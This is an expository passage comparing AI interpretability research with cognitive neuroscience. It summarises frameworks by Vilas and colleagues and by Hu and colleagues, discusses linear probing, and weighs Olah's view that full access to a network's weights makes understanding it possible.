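Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that cognitive neuroscience and AI interpretability have the same goals and obstacles. In their view, the fields differ in principle only in the material they study, since brains are opaque and networks are accessible. They criticise many AI studies for finding a component that affects a behaviour without explaining what the component does. For example, researchers located factual knowledge in the middle layers of a GPT model, but knowing where a fact was stored did not reliably show them how to edit it.

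Their remedy is to explain a behaviour at four connected levels. Take a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris":

| Level | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Task | Given a subject and a relation, supply the missing fact |
| Algorithm | Raise the scores of words linked to France and to capitals, combine them, and choose the highest |
| Basic operation | Detect a pattern and write the information that goes with it |
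| Parts | Particular neurons or attention heads |

The basic operation is essentially a receptive field paired with a projective field. The upper levels suggest what to look for in each, which provides a starting point for the regress. They also make it possible to show that the explanation is wrong. Vilas and colleagues recommend asking how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent, and testing the method on systems whose design is already known.

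Vilas and colleagues also use neuroscience to warn against relying on access to a network's internals. Some neuroscientists expected complete maps of the brain's connections to lead to explanations of thought, but the results were disappointing. Vilas and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a simple match between circuits and mental abilities. They add that researchers who claim to start without a theory still make assumptions when they choose what to record and change.

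Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a narrower proposal. They argue that researchers in both fields often treat evidence for one claim as if it supported a stronger one. Their principles separate the claims:

| Subject | What a researcher should ask |
|---|---|
| Measurement | How much does the result depend on the method? |
| Object of study | Is a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a whole population the right unit? |
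| Use | Does the network use this information or merely contain it? |
| Role | What does the component do, apart from being needed? |
| Organisation | How do the components depend on one another? |
| Stability | What stays the same across training runs, tasks and models? |

The answer to the last question can lead the researcher to reconsider the choice of unit. For example, if individual features change between autoencoders but the region they cover does not, the region may be the better object to explain. Hu and colleagues consider autoencoder features "underdetermined" as mechanisms because a model's activity can be divided into features in more than one way.

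Hu and colleagues illustrate the question about organisation with an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity recovered soon afterwards, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the delay ended. Each side could apparently restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have shown.

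The distinctions are sound, and several match errors researchers have made. But Hu and colleagues do not test whether studies that follow their principles reach more reliable conclusions. Their advice on roles also requires a researcher to state in advance what a component might do, which is difficult when its targets have no known meaning.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activity. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear probing is essentially the same as an established method for analysing brain scans. A weakness of both methods is that they can find information the system never uses.

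Ideas can also move from AI to neuroscience. Serre and Pavlick (2025) suggest in *From Prediction to Understanding* testing whether relations between concepts in the brain follow consistent directions, as they often do in language models. They caution that evolution and development shaped the brain in ways that have no counterpart in model training, so brains and models may work differently even when they behave alike.

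Olah's note is more optimistic about access. He says that he knows little about neuroscience, but that the weights and the rules for each neuron give researchers, in principle, all they need to understand a network by reasoning. He wants them to use these advantages as fully as possible. On this view, many of the older cautions look like responses to poor instruments. The hand-built curve detectors support him, because no physiologist can test an explanation by building a replacement for part of a brain.

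Olah's own work still uses the older methods. The evidence for the curve detectors included tuning curves, and he and his colleagues compared their standard of proof with that of neuroscience. They also worked on an image network in which many neurons were fairly easy to interpret. The tiny transformer is harder to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson knew every weight in it and could measure what each one did, but they estimate that tens of millions of virtual weights would still need explaining. They suspect that choosing better units would solve this problem.
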